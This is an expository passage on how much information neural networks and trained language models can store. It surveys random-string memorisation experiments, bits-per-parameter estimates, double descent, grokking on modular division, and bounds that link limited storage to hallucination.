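Grohs and colleagues apply the result to networks with $W$ non-zero weights, each stored using on the order of $(\log_2W)^2$ bits. The probability that at least one such network comes within $\varepsilon$ of the target has a bound of the same form, with $R$ replaced by a constant times $W\lceil\log_2(1+W)\rceil^2$. This bound does not depend on how the weights are found. Up to logarithmic factors, a typical target therefore needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ weights, and ReLU networks of roughly that size are enough for every function in the class.

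"Typical" here refers to a distribution constructed for the proof, not to the functions that arise in practice. Every code also has exceptions, because its designer can assign a short codeword to any particular function, however irregular. The theorem guarantees only that these exceptions have negligible probability under that distribution.

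## How many bits trained language models store

Counting arguments give an upper bound on how much information an architecture can store under any setting of its weights, but training reaches only some of those settings. Storage capacity is the number of bits about the training data that experimenters can detect in a trained network, so it depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture.

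### Measuring storage with random strings

A language model that gives a text $x$ the probability $p(x)$ can encode $x$ in $-\log_2p(x)$ bits, and training on $x$ shortens this code. The code gets shorter if the network stores details of $x$, and also if it learns about the process that generates such texts. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) calls the first unintended memorisation and the second generalisation. For example, a model that correctly completes a training text about the value of $2^{100}$ may remember the digits or may be able to do the arithmetic.

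To separate these causes, they compare the trained model $\hat\Theta$ with a reference model $\Theta$ that represents the process behind the data $X$. Writing $H$ for entropy, they define unintended memorisation as

$$H(X\mid\Theta)-H(X\mid\Theta,\hat\Theta).$$

This is the number of bits that the trained model saves someone who already has the reference model. Generalisation is the rest of the mutual information between the data and the trained model. For a single text, they estimate unintended memorisation from the two models' code lengths, as

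$$\max\left(0,\ \log_2\frac{p_{\hat\Theta}(x)}{p_\Theta(x)}\right).$$

For ordinary text, the estimate depends on the choice of reference model because nobody knows the true process that generates the text. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by generating random sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704, and no sequence helps to predict another. If a trained network encodes $n$ sequences in fewer than $704n$ bits, the difference is information that the network stored.

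The experiments used GPT-2-type transformers with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each. The networks stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the content of some 35,700 sequences. Across architectures, the figure ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter in 16-bit precision.

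As a check, they fixed the number of sequences at 4,096 and varied the length instead. They predicted that a network would store either all the data or 3.64 bits per parameter, whichever was smaller. Their predictions were off by 1.7% on average. With sequences of 256 tokens, the data contained 11.5 million bits and the network stored 2.44 million. They had predicted 2.45 million.

Doubling the training precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount models stored only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

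### Why the measurements differ

Other experiments give about 0.5 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token measurement on a network with 2.2 million parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used made-up biographies, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used random facts of the form (subject, relation, object). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) trained small transformers on random labels, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) trained them on random binary sequences.

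| Experiment | Material | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | 1,000,000 steps | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | random tokens | 16,000 steps | 3.0 |
| Tan and colleagues | random tokens | 256,000 steps | 4.0 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts | up to 40,000 exposures per fact | 2.0–2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | biographies | 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 |
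| Allen-Zhu and Li | biographies | 100 exposures per fact | 1 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | up to 5,000 passes, strong regularisation | 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | binary sequences of unequal frequency | 80,000–200,000 steps | 0.5–1 |

Much of the variation comes from differences in training time. When Tan and colleagues stopped training their network, the amount it stored was still rising by 2–4% with each doubling of training time. The number of times a network trains on each example varies even more than the number of steps. When Morris and colleagues trained their 6.86-million-parameter network on about as many sequences as it could hold, they used each one roughly 57,000 times. In the longest runs of Nguyen and colleagues, the most common sequence appeared about four million times and the rarest only about 40 times. Nguyen and colleagues also counted all 100 bits of a sequence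 as stored once a network predicted 90% of them correctly, although specifying a sequence to that accuracy can take as little as 53 bits.

Networks also store new data faster after earlier training. Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the training sequences with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen, and the largest one-layer network learned some new sequences from a single presentation. The old and new sequences shared only their format, so the earlier training must have improved how the network stores and retrieves sequences.

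The experiments also count different things. It takes about 48 bits to specify one person's attributes in the biographies, such as birth date, university and employer. Allen-Zhu and Li count the bits in such facts but not the varied wording of the sentences. Song and Ye count only one label of about 6.8 bits for each input. They also trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and strong weight decay, both of which can hinder memorisation. Their capacity estimate comes from networks with only about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters. They did not determine which of these differences makes their figure so low.

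Architecture mattered less than exposure in the biography experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li found that with 1,000 exposures, all the architectures they tested stored close to 2 bits per parameter, even those without the feed-forward layers that usually follow attention. With 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as the LLaMA and Mistral designs. Where the trainable weights are placed matters more when most of the network is frozen. Tan and colleagues found that small adaptors on feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.03 for adaptors of about the same size on attention layers.

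Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier work underestimated transformers because it tuned and trained them too little. In their experiments, the number of facts that a one-layer transformer could recall perfectly grew exponentially with its width. This can be consistent with the finding that storage is proportional to the number of parameters, because the parameters they count for this comparison exclude the embedding table, which has one vector for each entity and relation. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and the network had 4,617 parameters outside the table. At 32 bits each, those parameters could hold at most 148,000 bits, so the table must have held most of the information. With the table included, storage stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter across the six largest datasets.

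Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, at 2 bits per parameter. They estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain. The prediction assumes that the model is exposed to each fact about 1,000 times and that little of the training text is useless. When seven-eighths of the text was useless, the amount stored from facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of each useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

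### Measured storage and the capacity ceiling

A two-part code relates these measurements to the architecture's capacity $C$. The first part specifies the trained network's function, which takes $C$ bits, and the second uses the network to encode the random dataset. Together the two parts cannot be shorter on average than the entropy of the data, so encoding the data with the network saves at most $C$ bits on average, apart from small overheads. Measured storage is therefore a lower bound on capacity.

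$C$ cannot exceed the number of bits in the weights. For the 16-bit networks of Morris and colleagues, it lies between about 3.5 and 16 bits per parameter. The measurements cannot determine how much of this gap comes from weight settings that compute the same function and how much from functions that training failed to reach. Morris and colleagues point out that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best weights, so another training method might store more.

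Allen-Zhu and Li narrowed the range by rounding the weights of trained networks. At 8 bits per weight, the networks kept their full 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a quarter of the 8-bit ceiling. At 4 bits, they kept only 0.7 bits per parameter. Networks trained with 4-bit weights might hold more, since these were rounded only after training.

Theoretical constructions can store far more bits per parameter than any of the trained networks, if the weights are precise enough. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorise $N$ facts with about $\sqrt N$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. A million yes-or-no facts could then be stored in about 1,000 parameters, each of which must hold about 1,000 bits.

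### When the data exceed storage

Once a network is full, adding random sequences to its training data barely changes the total number of bits it stores, so the average per sequence falls. Morris and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained networks on web text, in sequences of 64 tokens with duplicates removed. Unintended memorisation first rose with the size of the dataset, then fell as the networks learned patterns that also applied to new text.

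Test loss rose as the information in the dataset approached the network's storage capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. This is a form of double descent in which the amount of data varies instead of the size of the network. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network with no room left to memorise examples separately must share information between them, and that this sharing leads to generalisation.

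They also report double descent on random strings, which sharing cannot explain. No model can predict new random strings better than uniform guessing, so a falling test loss on them means only that the network has become less confident in wrong predictions. Part of the fall in test loss on real text could have the same cause.

Once a model's storage is full, it is also harder to tell from its loss whether a particular text was in its training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for the success of such tests and checked it on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.56 billion parameters. The tests' F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.96 when they trained the model on 19 million sequences and 0.55 when they trained it on 171 million.

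Some sequences are exceptions to these averages. One network with 20 million parameters could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence from its first token, even though it was trained on more text than it could store. Of the 20 sequences it had memorised most strongly, 17 contained text in languages other than English, which were rare in the data.

### Does full storage cause generalisation?

Filling a network's storage is neither sufficient nor necessary for generalisation. Random strings fill the storage without producing any generalisation. The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues had room to memorise its training labels, yet it generalised well when trained on the true labels.

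Song and Ye examined the question in more detail using grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it succeeds on new data. They trained transformers on division modulo a prime $p$, using half of all possible pairs of numbers. Many networks with more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers did not memorise them first, which suggests that generalisation does not have to wait until storage is full. For $p=107$, memorising the training answers would take about 38,400 bits. A network with 137,000 parameters has an estimated storage capacity of about 107,000 bits, yet it generalised with no delay in at least one of ten runs.

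They explain this by comparing two learning times. Generalisation time is the number of passes through the training data before a network gets 99% of new division problems right. Memorisation time is the number it needs to fit 99% of a set of random labels with the same information content as the division answers. If the labels would fill a fraction $f$ of the network's storage, memorisation takes about

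$$12.1\,e^{11.1f}$$

passes. That is about 37 passes when the labels need a tenth of the storage and about 3,100 when they need half. A network with moderate spare room can therefore find the rule for division before it has had time to memorise the answers. A much larger network memorises quickly and finds the rule later, which produces grokking.

Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking became consistent. Both sizes grow with the prime, so some correlation was likely, but the first predicted the second better than the prime alone or the size needed for memorisation did. Grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. The fitted formulas also implied that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found five exceptions at primes from 173 to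 191, but none among the network sizes they tried at 193, 197 and 199.

Limited storage still matters in this account. For several primes, the smallest networks that solved the task had slightly too few parameters to memorise the answers, so they must have found a more compact solution. Storage also affects how long memorisation takes. But the evidence comes from small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, and the tests that varied depth and the scale of the initial weights were inconclusive. These results don't show which process is faster in a language model trained on ordinary text.

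### False recall from limited storage

Limited storage can also make a model confident about false statements. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) considers a model that must recognise $n$ true statements scattered at random among a much larger number $u$ of plausible ones. The remaining statements count as false.

Suppose the model accepts every true statement and also a fraction $q$ of the false ones. Each state of its memory then determines a set of about $qu$ accepted statements. Only about a fraction $q^n$ of all possible lists of $n$ facts lie entirely within that set. A memory of $B$ bits has $2^B$ states, and together they must cover every possible list, so

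$$B\ge n\log_2\frac1q.$$

With $b$ bits per fact, a model that accepts every true statement must also accept at least a fraction $2^{-b}$ of the false ones. For example, storing a list of 10,000 valid 13-digit codes exactly takes about 31 bits per code. With only 10 bits per code, a model that accepts all the valid codes must also accept about one in every 1,024 invalid codes, which is nearly ten billion codes.

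This counting bound was already known for data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set. Guo and Li extend it to models that express degrees of confidence. They prove that, when true statements are rare, the minimum storage per fact is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of confidence scores on true and false statements that the allowed error permits. Under logarithmic loss, the only optimal strategy gives the same high confidence to every true statement and to a fraction $2^{-b}$ of the false ones, and zero confidence to the rest. A confidence threshold therefore cannot remove those high-confidence false statements without also removing the true ones.

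Forgetting some facts would reduce false acceptance. With an average of 10 bits per fact, a model that rejects half of the true statements could accept as few as one false statement in four million. Logarithmic loss discourages rejecting true statements because it penalises near-zero confidence in them extremely heavily. The tendency towards false recall rather than forgetting therefore depends on both limited storage and how training penalises errors.

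Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones, as the theory predicts. The information implied by the confidence scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the observed errors, and the networks stored about 2 bits per parameter.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, analyse wrong answers to questions instead. A learner sees the answers to $M$ of $N$ questions, each with $K$ equally likely answers, and keeps at most $B$ bits. Its average error over all the questions is at least

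$$\frac MN\,\delta\!\left(\frac BM\right)+\left(1-\frac MN\right)\left(1-\frac1K\right),$$

where $\delta(r)$ is the lowest error rate possible with $r$ bits per answer. The first term comes from the rate–distortion limit that also applies to targets too complex for an architecture, and the second from guessing the answers that the learner never saw. With ten possible answers, 160 bits can hold 48 answers exactly. If the learner sees 500 answers, its error on those 500 is at least 65%. Storing 48 of them and guessing the rest would give 81%.

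Wang and colleagues tested the pattern by training small adaptors to teach existing language models random facts. Errors on these facts rose with the number of facts, and larger adaptors could hold more facts before errors increased. The researchers did not measure the adaptors' storage in bits, so the experiments support the predicted trend but not the numerical bound.
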